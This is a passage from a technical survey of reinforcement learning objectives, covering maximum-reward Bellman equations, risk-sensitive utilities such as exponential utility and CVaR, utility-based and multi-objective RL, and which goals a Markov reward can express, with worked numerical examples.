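The gamble is better because the agent keeps its 6 if the second reward is 0. The rule first averages 12 and 0 to get 6, then compares that with the 6 already received, so it selects the safe option. Wei Cui and Wei Yu proved in 2023 that replacing the sum in the Bellman equation with a maximum works only when outcomes don't depend on chance, and showed that chance also causes problems for other scores that are not sums.

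### Remembering the best reward so far

Veviurko and colleagues repaired the rule by adding a number y to the state, the best reward so far. They define the value of a state as v(s, y) = E[max(y, G)], where G is the largest discounted reward still to come. The new Bellman equation is

v(s, y) = γ · E[max(y′, v(s′, y′))], with y′ = max(r, y)/γ

Dividing by γ accounts for the discount on later rewards. If the best reward so far is 6 and γ is 0.9, the next reward must exceed 6.67 to beat it. The true values satisfy the equation with or without the outer maximum, but without it a value of 0 everywhere would also be a solution. The update that includes the outer maximum is a contraction with factor γ, so its solution is unique.

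The best action can now depend on the past. In the example, an agent that has already received 6 should gamble, but an agent that has received nothing should play safe, because the gamble is then worth only 6 on average. If both situations are equally common, an agent that knows y can average (9 + 8)/2 = 8.5, while an agent that sees only the state can average at most 8, by always playing safe. Leaving the state unchanged, which Tang and colleagues present as an advantage of their method, therefore lowers performance in cases like this one.

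In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) also add information about past rewards to the state, but for a wider range of scores. They then use the change in the score at each step as an ordinary reward to be summed. A small, constant amount of extra information was enough for every score they studied.

In experiments, Veviurko and colleagues adapted PPO and TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, to maximise the largest reward, and used them to train agents whose real goal was to reach a target. In one task, the agent rolled a ball through a maze where some cells gave rewards, which grew larger towards the goal. The adapted versions worked at all four spacings of the rewarded cells, while the standard versions often settled for a poor policy when these cells were far apart. The researchers had chosen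 the reward's main setting by testing the standard algorithms, so this tuning did not favour the new method.

An agent that maximises the sum of rewards has a reason to stay in a cell that keeps giving reward, but one that maximises the largest reward loses nothing by leaving, because y already records that cell's reward. When random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, the adapted TD3 still solved the maze, but a version using the 2020 rule gave highly inconsistent results. In two harder tasks, where a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, the adapted TD3 learned to reach the target and standard TD3 failed completely.

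### The same rewards under five rules

Tang and colleagues ran Q-learning three times with each rule in their three-by-four grid world, and each rule gave the same solution every time. They also tried the mean, which favoured paths with a high reward per step.

They then trained TD3 on three simulated control tasks. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft earns rewards for approaching a pad, landing softly and staying upright, and loses points for burning fuel, hitting the ground hard or drifting away. Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Ant, a four-legged one, earn rewards for moving forward and staying upright, minus a penalty for effort. The sums and the discounted maximum used a discount factor of 0.99.

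| Rule | Lunar Lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | smooth, balanced landing | good on most measures | stable, efficient walking |
| Maximum | violent thrust, hard landings | lunges and loses balance | runs too fast and rolls over |
| Minimum | cautious descent | applies no force and falls | stays low and collapses |
| Sum plus maximum | close to the sum, slightly riskier | high peaks, occasional falls | fast but unstable |
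| Sum minus variance | stays in the air and never lands | controlled, slightly lower rewards | steady, with longer episodes |

The variance penalty keeps the lander in the air because a landing and a crash both produce a reward far from the others. Suppose a landing gives 100 on the last of 100 steps and every other step gives 0. The discounted sum is about 37 and the variance is 99, so a successful landing scores −62. Hovering gives 0 at every step, so hovering scores 0. The same penalty suits Ant because good walking produces similar rewards from step to step.

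The minimum likewise produces caution only in some tasks. In Hopper, the lowest rewards usually come from the penalty for effort, so the agent avoids them by not using its joints, and then it falls over. The fall ends the episode, and the rewards the agent would have earned by staying upright don't affect the minimum. A designer who uses the minimum to make an agent safe must therefore check which event has the lowest reward.

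These descriptions are based on sample trajectories and on measures averaged over four training runs. They are good evidence that the rules lead to different behaviour, but four runs are too few to estimate how often a given rule makes a robot fall.

### What the portfolio test supports

The most practical test used historical prices for 11 sectors of the S&P 500 share index from 2006 to 2021. An agent divided its money among the sectors, and the score was the Sharpe ratio. The test covered ten overlapping periods, each with five years for training, one for validation and one for testing. Tang and colleagues compared their version of PPO with DiffSharpe, an older method that rewards each step with an approximate change in the Sharpe ratio, and with the method of Nägele and colleagues. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs with different random seeds.

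| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years |
|---|---|
| DiffSharpe | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Nägele and colleagues | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method has the highest mean, but the spreads are large compared with the differences. If the five results for each method are independent, the standard error of a mean is its standard deviation divided by √5, or about 0.41 for the new method and 0.35 for Nägele and colleagues' method. The new method's mean is 0.64 higher than theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.6 to 1.9, and 0.83 higher than DiffSharpe's, with an interval from about −0.8 to 2.4. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with a large advantage, no advantage or a moderate disadvantage. If the true difference from Nägele and colleagues' method were 0.64, around 30 runs of each method would give a good chance of detecting it.

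Running more seeds would not show whether the advantage would hold in other markets, because all the runs use the same ten test years. Some of the spread may come from differences between good and bad years. Comparing the methods within each year would remove that variation and could give a clearer result from the same runs.

The explanation for the higher mean is uncertain too. Tang and colleagues attribute it to optimising the exact Sharpe ratio rather than a substitute. But in describing another experiment, they acknowledge that their version of PPO aggregates expected rewards, because its policy chooses actions at random. The portfolio agent also uses PPO, so the same caveat should apply. Aggregating expected rewards instead of actual ones can make a large difference when the ratio includes a standard deviation. If every step gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal odds, the expected reward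 is always 5, so the expected rewards have a standard deviation of zero, even though the rewards on an actual trajectory vary between 0 and 10.

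## What does a utility function add to the expected return?

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure return of 10 and a gamble that returns 0 or 25 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher expected return, 12.5, so an agent that maximises expected return will take it. A person with rent to pay might still prefer the sure return of 10.

An agent can also have this preference if it maximises the expected value of u(G), where G is the return and u is a utility function. If u is the square root, the sure return has a utility of 3.16 and the gamble has an expected utility of (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the agent takes the sure return. Under this utility function, the first 10 units of return add 3.16 units of utility and the next 15 add only 1.84. The gamble is worth the same as a sure return of 6.25, whose square root is also 2.5.

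A utility function, which people often confuse with the reward function or the aggregation rule, comes after both. It takes the return of a whole trajectory and determines how far a good outcome can make up for a bad one. Taking the square root of each reward instead of the return would give a different objective. Ten rewards of 1 would then score 10 and a single reward of 10 would score 3.16, although both trajectories have a return of 10.

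The utility must also come before the average over random outcomes. Taking the square root after averaging gives 3.54 for the gamble and 3.16 for the sure return, so the gamble again ranks higher. With a single objective, applying any increasing function after the average preserves the ranking by expected return.

### Exponential utility and conditional value at risk

Exponential utility uses the function u(G) = −e^(−βG), where β sets the degree of risk aversion. Researchers usually convert the expected utility back into units of return, which gives the entropic risk measure:

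Entr_β(G) = −(1/β) · log E[e^(−βG)]

A positive β makes the agent avoid risk and a negative β makes it seek risk. As β approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean. With β = 0.1, the expectation for the gamble is (1 + e^(−2.5))/2 = 0.541, so the gamble is worth 6.14 and the agent takes the sure 10. With β = 0.01, the gamble is worth 11.72 and the agent takes it. The preference switches at a β of about 0.033. These values of β depend on the units of reward. If a designer recorded the same rewards in pence instead of pounds, β would have to be 100 times smaller to produce the same choices.

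Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. If q(t) is the return that separates the worst fraction t of outcomes from the rest, then

CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · ∫ q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to α

For α = 0.5, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so its CVaR is 0. For α = 0.8, the worst 80% consists of the 50% with a return of 0 and another 30% with a return of 25, so the CVaR is (0.3 × 25)/0.8 = 9.375. The gamble's CVaR is higher than the sure return only when α exceeds 5/6, and at α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean. A common shortcut takes the mean of all returns up to and including q(α). This matches the integral for continuous distributions, but for this gamble at α = 0.8 it gives 12.5 instead of 9.375.

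### When the best action depends on past rewards

Now suppose the agent first receives 0 or 16 with equal odds, and then faces the same choice. It could play safe in both cases, gamble in both cases, or let the choice depend on the first reward.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected square root | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play safe | 18 | 4.13 | 10 |
| Always gamble | 20.5 | 3.85 | 8 |
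| Gamble only after 16 | 19.25 | 4.18 | 10 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 19.25 | 3.80 | 12.5 |

Each measure ranks a different option highest. The square-root agent becomes more willing to gamble as its collected reward grows. Once it has collected w, its expected utility is √(w + 10) for the safe option and (√w + √(w + 25))/2 for the gamble, so it prefers the gamble when w exceeds 5.625.

CVaR favours the opposite policy. If the agent plays safe after the 16, it finishes with 26, so the worst half of the outcomes consists of the trajectories that began with 0. CVaR is the mean of that half, which is 12.5 if the agent gambles after the 0 and 10 if it plays safe. Yet with the same α, an agent that faced only the second step would play safe.

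*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the field into static and dynamic risk problems. A static problem applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole trajectory, as in the table. A dynamic problem applies it at every step. A dynamic CVaR agent would therefore always play safe here, and its static CVaR would be 10 instead of 12.5.

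A policy that sees only the current state cannot follow either of the last two rows. The remedy is to add the running total w to the state. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end as the Bellman equation does, then applies again:

v(s, w) = max over actions of E[v(s′, w + r)], with v(end, w) = u(w)

With the square-root utility, the value at the choice is 3.16 if w = 0 and 5.20 if w = 16. The value at the start is their average, 4.18, as in the table. The agent could also treat the change in utility at each step, u(w + r) − u(w), as an ordinary reward. Nägele and colleagues do this for other scores.

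CVaR requires one more step, because no single function u reproduces it. The usual method rewrites it with a target b:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[max(b − G, 0)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below the target. For a fixed b, minimising the shortfall is an expected-utility problem, and the agent only has to remember how much of the target remains. In the example with b = 25, an agent whose first reward is 0 still needs 25, and its expected shortfall is 15 if it plays safe and 12.5 if it gambles. If the first reward is 16, it needs 9 more, and playing safe leaves no shortfall. The average shortfall is therefore 6.25, and 25 − 6.25/0.5 = 12.5. An outer search over b finds no better target.

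Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same step, subtracting each reward from the remaining target, for agents that learn their rewards from unreliable human judgements.

Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock. When rewards are discounted, they divide the stock by γ at every step to keep it on the same scale as future rewards. They prove that when the state includes the stock, dynamic programming can optimise any expected utility in an undiscounted task with a finite horizon.

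Their guarantee for endless discounted tasks needs two further conditions. Multiplying all returns by γ must not change the agent's preferences, and small changes in return must not cause disproportionate changes in utility. The second condition rules out, for example, a utility that is 1 for any return above 0 and 0 otherwise. Under this utility, an agent that can take a reward of 1 now or later loses nothing by waiting one more step, as long as it eventually takes the reward. The method can therefore produce an agent that waits forever, much like the agent in Hutter's example that never presses its button.

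### Utilities that need no running total

Tracking the running total multiplies the number of states by the number of values the total can take. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows which measures an agent can optimise exactly without tracking this total in undiscounted tasks with a finite horizon. Among measures that change continuously with the distribution of returns, they are the mean, exponential utility and any measure that ranks returns in the same way as one of these.

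The proof relies on two properties that dynamic programming requires. The first is independence, which means that an agent that prefers one lottery to another does not reverse that preference when both are mixed with the same third lottery. CVaR violates independence. At α = 0.5 it ranks the sure 10 above the gamble, but it reverses the ranking when each is mixed in equal parts with a sure 26, as in the table. According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem, continuous measures that satisfy independence rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

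The second property is translation: adding the same amount to every outcome must not reverse a preference. The square root fails, because adding more than 5.625 makes the gamble better. A utility passes only if u(x + w) = a(w) · u(x) + b(w), with a(w) positive, and the only continuous increasing functions of this form are straight lines and exponentials. For exponential utility the past reward factors out of the expectation:

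E[e^(−β(w + G))] = e^(−βw) · E[e^(−βG)]

Every available action has the same first factor, so the agent can ignore it. The Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over actions of −(1/β) · log E[e^(−β(r + v(s′)))]

With β = 0.1, the agent in the two-step example plays safe whatever the first reward was.

The theorem also applies to distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of returns rather than only the mean. Marthe and colleagues show that this extra information does not make more measures available for optimization. Measuring a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a given policy's return but cannot directly find the policy with the best variance.

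With discounting, the best policy depends on time even under exponential utility. After t steps, the remaining return has weight γᵗ, so the agent's effective risk aversion is βγᵗ. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, an agent offered the choice between 10 and the gamble takes the 10 during the first ten steps and gambles from step 11 on.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) proves that risk aversion fades in this way for a broad class of smooth utilities. For exponential utility, it also bounds the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after a given step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the loss from switching after 20 steps is at most about 0.018.

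In the same paper, Moghimi and colleagues used a small grid to show how discounting and risk aversion interact. The agent commits to one of six targets, each of which gives either a guaranteed reward or one of two equally likely rewards. More distant targets take longer to reach. They compared ordinary discounting with hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + t). The hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly later.

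| Risk measure | Best target, γ = 0.8 | Best target, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | second: 70 or 0 | first: 40 or 0 |
| Exponential, β = 0.5 | third: 40 or 10 | fifth: 70 or 20 |
| Exponential, β = 1.5 | fourth: 20 for certain | sixth: 40 or 30 |

Each of the six combinations has a different best target. Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target but makes both risk-averse agents choose a farther one, so predicting the effect of the discount requires knowing the utility function.

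### Recent results on risk-sensitive agents

Pires and colleagues trained an agent 30 times on a four-by-four grid and tested each trained agent at several risk levels (α) without retraining it. One exit gave a reward of 1, and another gave 3, but the cells next to the second exit gave a reward of −2 half the time. When α was small, the agent went to the safe exit, and as α rose it chose the risky exit more often.

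Some episodes ended with a return of 0, which is poor at any risk level. Estimation errors had made every action look equally good, so the agent acted at random. Actions can also tie when the calculations are exact, because once an agent has reached its target b, the shortfall is 0 whatever it does next.

In a second grid, the agent maximised the mean of the best fraction of outcomes. This suits a search for new algorithms, where one excellent result is valuable and the researcher can discard the failures. The safest routes gave a return of about 2.99. The riskiest averaged 2.24 but gave 4.48 one time in eight. For fractions of 0.1 or less, the agent reached 4.48 about one time in eight. When the fraction was close to 1 and the agent should have taken the safest routes, it averaged 2.6, so learning errors still noticeably reduced its return.

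The 2011 method gives the agent few informative rewards along the way, and its equation can have spurious solutions unless one restricts the candidates. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) present a version that gives a reward at every step and has a contractive update, which guarantees a single solution. They prove that their algorithms converge, and they bound the error from rounding the extra number in the state.

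Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, avoid the extra number. They note that exponential utility takes less computation to optimise than CVaR, but that β is harder to interpret. They therefore compute the optimal policies for all values of β and use this set to approximate the best policy for CVaR or for the probability of reaching a threshold. They report strong performance on a variety of problems, but the approximation can still miss the best policy. In the two-step example, the set contains only "always play safe" and "always gamble", so the highest CVaR in the set is 10, while the best policy achieves 12.5.

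### Several objectives at once

When a task has several kinds of reward, the return is a list of numbers. A utility function can turn the list into one number, but then it matters whether one applies the function before or after averaging the returns, even if the function is increasing.

Suppose a drone supplies a camp with food and water. Under the bulk policy, each trip brings either 3 units of food or 3 units of water, with equal probability. Under the mixed policy, each trip brings 1 unit of each. The camp needs both, so its utility is the amount of food multiplied by the amount of water.

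| Policy | Food and water per trip | Expected amounts | Utility of expected amounts | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk | 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bulk policy is better if the camp can store supplies, because 100 trips will bring about 150 units of each, but it is useless if the camp must rely on what a single trip brings. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, in which one policy has 1.5 times the expected return of another in both objectives but a utility of zero in every episode. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats the survey's advice to use the utility of the expected return when a policy will run many times and its returns accumulate, and the expected utility when it will run only a few times or its returns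 do not accumulate.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that a single task may need utility at several points. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus noise. The workers' skills are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, and the tasks' toxicities are 70, 25 and 10. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in one day or 400 in a month.

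An algorithm that applied utility to each day's doses mostly kept the most skilled worker on the most toxic task. Without noise, that worker's dose is 17.5 a day, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to 525 over 30 days. An algorithm that maximised the expected utility of the monthly totals rotated the workers and kept each near 400, though some daily doses exceeded 25. Applying utility to the average monthly totals protected the two more skilled workers but not the third, who often got the most toxic task. A fourth algorithm, which multiplied all three utilities together, gave the third worker that task even more often.

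Mertens and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration. They trained each algorithm with only three random seeds. They also used a different algorithm for each objective, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms rather than the objectives. But the doses alone show that a schedule can satisfy the daily limit and break the monthly one.

### Utility-based reinforcement learning

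*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying this approach to tasks with a single reward. The reward would describe what happens in the environment, such as the tonnes of ore a mine produces, and a separate utility function would describe what the user wants. Ordinary reinforcement learning is then the special case in which the utility equals the return. The paper also treats the discount factor as part of the user's utility, since it doesn't come from the environment.

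One of their examples is a mining company that must choose between its usual operations and risky exploration. If it produces too little to fulfil its contracts, it pays a penalty p and suffers damage to its reputation, h, which is hard to estimate. With a price d per tonne, the utility is

u(G) = d · G − (p + h) if the company breaks its contracts, and d · G otherwise

Suppose the price is 1, the contracts require 80 tonnes and the penalty is 10. The usual operations produce 100 tonnes, while exploration produces 40 or 200 with equal probability. The usual operations have a utility of 100, and exploration has an expected utility of 120 − (10 + h)/2. Exploration is better if h is below 30, so the managers only need to judge whether h exceeds 30.

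The most obvious objection to utility functions is that users seldom know their own. The proposal addresses this in the same way. An agent would learn a set of policies, each optimal for a different utility function, and the user would choose among them after seeing how they behave. One neural network can learn all the policies if it receives the utility function as an input, so that experience gathered for one utility function also helps with the others. A user whose preferences change later can switch policies without retraining.

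The same idea is useful for comparing agents. If one agent always returns 10 and another returns 0 or 25 with equal probability, an evaluator can report that the first has the higher CVaR for α below 5/6 and the second for α above it. This is more informative than the two means. The evaluator can calculate it from recorded returns, but those returns don't show how well either algorithm would have done if trained for that utility.

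Vamplew and colleagues also suggest the utility −|ω − G|, where ω is the desired return, for agents that should stop when they have enough. It is meant to discourage side effects such as taking resources that others need. Pires and colleagues trained agents with such a utility in a simple grid without randomness. The average return was 4.98 when they requested 5 and −1.85 when they requested −2.

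Curved utilities also make reward shaping harder for the designer. Designers often add shaping rewards to guide learning, and under an ordinary sum these can leave the best policy unchanged. For example, adding 6 to every trajectory's return doesn't change the ranking by expected return. With the square-root utility, however, it would make an agent with nothing else switch from the sure 10 to the gamble, because 6 exceeds the threshold of 5.625. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the agent may have to treat the shaping reward as a separate objective.

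Their paper is a proposal without experiments. Learning many policies only partly answers the objection about unknown utilities, because someone must still choose the formula that contains the unknown quantity. Under the mining formula, for example, missing the contracts by one tonne does as much harm as missing them by 40. If the managers disagree, no value of h will give them the right policy.

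## Which goals can a Markov reward express?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, proposed in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives. If this is true, a designer can describe any goal by choosing suitable rewards and adding them up, without needing maxima, risk measures or utility functions. Bowling and colleagues explain that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy held, and every goal can be expressed this way, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

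The goals a reward can express depend on its inputs. Most algorithms assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, so most of the research is about which goals this kind of reward can express.

### Goals as preferences between lotteries

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to histories, and a history is a finite list of transitions, each with an observation and an action. Bowling and colleagues start from four axioms of rational preference that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In the table, A, B and C are lotteries, and some examples use histories that end with an apple, a banana or chocolate.

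| Axiom | Requirement | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or both are equally good | Having no view at all on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Apple over banana, banana over chocolate, chocolate over apple |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery does not change which is better | Apple over banana, but a coin flip for banana or chocolate over a coin flip for apple or chocolate |
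| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Apple over banana, but never risking the banana on a gamble for the apple with even a tiny chance of chocolate |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the banana is as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary.

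These four axioms already make the reward hypothesis true if the reward may depend on the whole history. The designer can reward each transition with the change in utility it causes, as Nägele and colleagues do. Suppose the goal is to maximize the largest number in a sequence, and the sequence is 3, 5, 4. The largest number so far is 3, then 5, then 5, so the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to 5. In general, though, computing such a reward requires remembering the whole history.

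### Temporal indifference

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the lottery t·A, the transition t happens first and a history drawn from A follows. The axiom requires that putting t before both A and B shrinks the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that is the same for every pair of lotteries.

Stating this without numbers for utility takes a trick. A is better than B by as much as C is better than D if a coin flip between A and D is exactly as good as a coin flip between B and C, because then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). An unfair coin can express that one difference is a multiple of another. With p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), the axiom is

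p(t·A) + (1 − p)B is as good as p(t·B) + (1 − p)A

If γ(t) = 1, the coin is fair. Suppose t is a ten-minute wait, A is a good concert and B is a dull lecture. One flip gives either the concert after the wait or the lecture at once, and the other gives either the lecture after the wait or the concert at once. Someone who satisfies the axiom with γ(t) = 1 doesn't mind which event the wait delays.

Under the axiom, waiting can weaken or erase a preference but cannot reverse it. This rules out a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, would take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110.

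Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, where the empty history has a utility of 0. The proof is short. Let A be the history h and B the empty history, and define r(t) as the utility of t alone. The axiom then gives

p · u(t·h) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · r(t) + (1 − p) · u(h)

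Dividing by p gives the formula, because (1 − p)/p = γ(t). Conversely, if the formula holds, then u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t) for every h, and rearranging this for two histories gives the axiom.

The theorem also gives a way to find the rewards from a person's choices. The utility of a transition comes from finding a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person considers equally good. The same method gives the utility of making that transition twice in a row. If collecting one can has a utility of 2 and collecting two in a row has a utility of 3, then 3 = 2 + γ · 2, so the discount γ is 0.5. The rewards are unique apart from their unit. Adding a constant to each of them would generally change the goal, because longer histories would include the constant more times.

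### Episodic, discounted and continuing tasks

Applying the formula repeatedly to a history with rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and discounts γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ gives

u = r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

The discount can differ between transitions, as in White's taxi simulation. If it is constant, u is the ordinary discounted return when the discount is below 1 and the total reward when it is 1. In an episodic task, the discount is 0 on the transition that ends the episode. For example, rewards of 2, 5 and 4 with discounts of 0.9, 0 and 1 give a utility of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which excludes the 4 because it comes after the discount of 0.

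Average reward also uses a discount of 1, with the running-total test that ranked the two loops at the fork. The policy with the higher average reward always passes this test because its advantage grows with the number of steps and eventually outweighs any early deficit. The test also ranks some policies with equal averages, such as two that differ only in a reward of 100 at the start.

Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with the case for letting the discount vary. In 2019, Pitis argued that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference people might consider rational, and he added axioms to the original four to justify a discount that depends on the state and action. He compared state-policy pairs rather than histories. Mehran Shakerinava and Siamak Ravanbakhsh simplified the approach in 2022 with a "memoryless" axiom, under which putting the same transition in front of two lotteries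 never changes which is better.

A goal can violate the memoryless axiom even when it combines two goals that each satisfy all five axioms. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a later result by Pitis and two colleagues, who added up rewards with different discount factors and found that the best policy may change over time. Suppose a robot serves two people with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and its goal is the sum of their discounted returns. Both people receive the same reward, either 1 at some step or 1.3 one step later. At the start, the immediate reward is worth 1 + 1 = 2 and the later one is worth 1.3 × (0.5 + 0.9) = 1.82, so the robot should take the 1. If both options are ten steps further away, the earlier one is worth 0.35 and the later one 0.41, so the robot should plan to wait. The summed goal violates the axiom because its preference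 between the two rewards depends on how far away they are.

### Testing exponential utility, the maximum and risk measures

Exponential utility passes the test if all rewards are non-negative. Let R be the undiscounted sum of the original rewards and u = 1 − exp(−βR), with β above 0. If a transition with reward r(t) comes first, then

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−βr(t)) · exp(−βR(h)) = [1 − exp(−βr(t))] + exp(−βr(t)) · u(h)

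This has the required form, with a new reward of 1 − exp(−βr(t)) and a discount of exp(−βr(t)). With β = 0.1, an original reward of 10 becomes 0.632, with a discount of 0.368. Each reward of 10 therefore acts like a 63.2% chance of ending the task with a prize of 1. The more the agent has already collected, the less later rewards can add, so the agent avoids risk even though it maximises an ordinary expected sum. A negative reward would need a discount above 1, which the fifth axiom does not allow.

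Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express exponential utility when the original and new rewards share a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. With this shared discount, if the two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which rules out any curved utility function. This theorem and the construction above are both correct, because the construction starts from an undiscounted sum and lets the discount vary.

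A Markov reward can express a maximum only in special cases. Suppose all rewards are non-negative, and let u be the largest reward in the history. Then u(t·h) is the larger of r(t) and u(h). If every reward is 0 or 1, a reward of 0 leaves the utility unchanged, which corresponds to a new reward of 0 and a discount of 1. A reward of 1 makes the utility 1, which corresponds to a new reward of 1 and a discount of 0. The goal is then to get a reward of 1 at least once.

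The formula fails if a reward of 2 is allowed. Consider a transition with reward 1 followed by histories whose largest rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The combined utilities are 1, 1 and 2. The first two require a new reward of 1 and a discount of 0, which would make the third utility 1 instead of 2. The maximum stays constant as u(h) increases to r(t) and then rises, but the formula allows only a straight line. Rescaling u can't help, because the preferences determine everything about u except its zero point and unit.

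The square-root utility and the mean reward of a trajectory also satisfy the first four axioms but violate the fifth. Under both, past rewards can reverse a later preference, so an agent may need information about those rewards in its state.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) violates the independence axiom, so no reward can express the whole preference, even one that depends on the full history. The outer search over targets avoids this problem for only one environment at a time, because the right target depends on the environment.

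Goals that subtract a penalty for variance have the same problem, although Bowling and colleagues attribute it only to the fifth axiom. In their example, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the score is the mean total reward minus three times its variance, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first reward guarantees a total of 1 and so scores 1. They suggest adding the first reward to the state, which allows a Markov reward to produce the right policy, but the preference still violates independence. A sure return of 2 scores higher than a sure return of 1, but if each is replaced by a return of 0 half the time, the order reverses, with scores of −2 and −0.25.

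### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a fixed environment instead. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for an agent, Bob, and can communicate it only by choosing a Markov reward. The states, actions, transition probabilities, starting state and discount factor are given. Alice's task can take one of three forms:

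- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- a partial ordering of policies, for example into great, good and forbidden ones, with the rest left unranked
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a given length, which might put reaching a goal within 30 steps first and reaching a nearer one within 20 steps second

For each form, they prove that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. One counterexample covers all three. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms x and y whatever it does, and works in each room with its left or right arm. To spread the wear, Alice wants it to use one arm in x and the other in y. If we write each policy as the arm used in x followed by the arm used in y, LR and RL are acceptable, while LL and RR are not.

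A policy's value is the total discounted reward from its choice in x plus the total from its choice in y. Call these totals X_L, X_R, Y_L and Y_R. Then

V(LR) + V(RL) = (X_L + Y_R) + (X_R + Y_L) = (X_L + Y_L) + (X_R + Y_R) = V(LL) + V(RR)

If LR and RL both have the highest possible value, the values of LL and RR must average to that same value. Neither can exceed it, so both must equal it. Any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal.

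Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where the agent must keep moving in one direction and any of the four will do. The agent's position does not show which direction it chose before. In later work, they solved the problem by adding information to the state. For example, if the robot's state includes the arm it used last, Alice can reward it for switching arms.

The robot's task also violates temporal indifference. Alice prefers the robot to use whichever arm in y it did not use in x. Changing the first transition therefore reverses her preference about the second, and no discount between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

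### Policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches

In another counterexample, the agent has two actions and starts in one of two states. The only acceptable policy chooses the second action in the starting state and the first action in the other state. Under this policy, the agent never reaches the other state. No reward can make the policy better than one that differs only in that unreached state, because both always collect the same rewards.

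Bowling and colleagues reply that this is a doubtful test of the reward hypothesis. The two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities, so a goal about what happens cannot favour one over the other. Pitis's axioms also rule out preferences between such policies.

The reply is convincing for an agent that will only run in this environment. A designer might care about the unreached state if somebody could push the robot into it, but then the environment in the counterexample is incomplete. Adding a small probability of a push would allow a reward to distinguish the two policies. The robot with two arms is the stronger counterexample because its acceptable and unacceptable policies behave differently from the start.

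### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. List every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state and is not itself acceptable. These are the neighbours.
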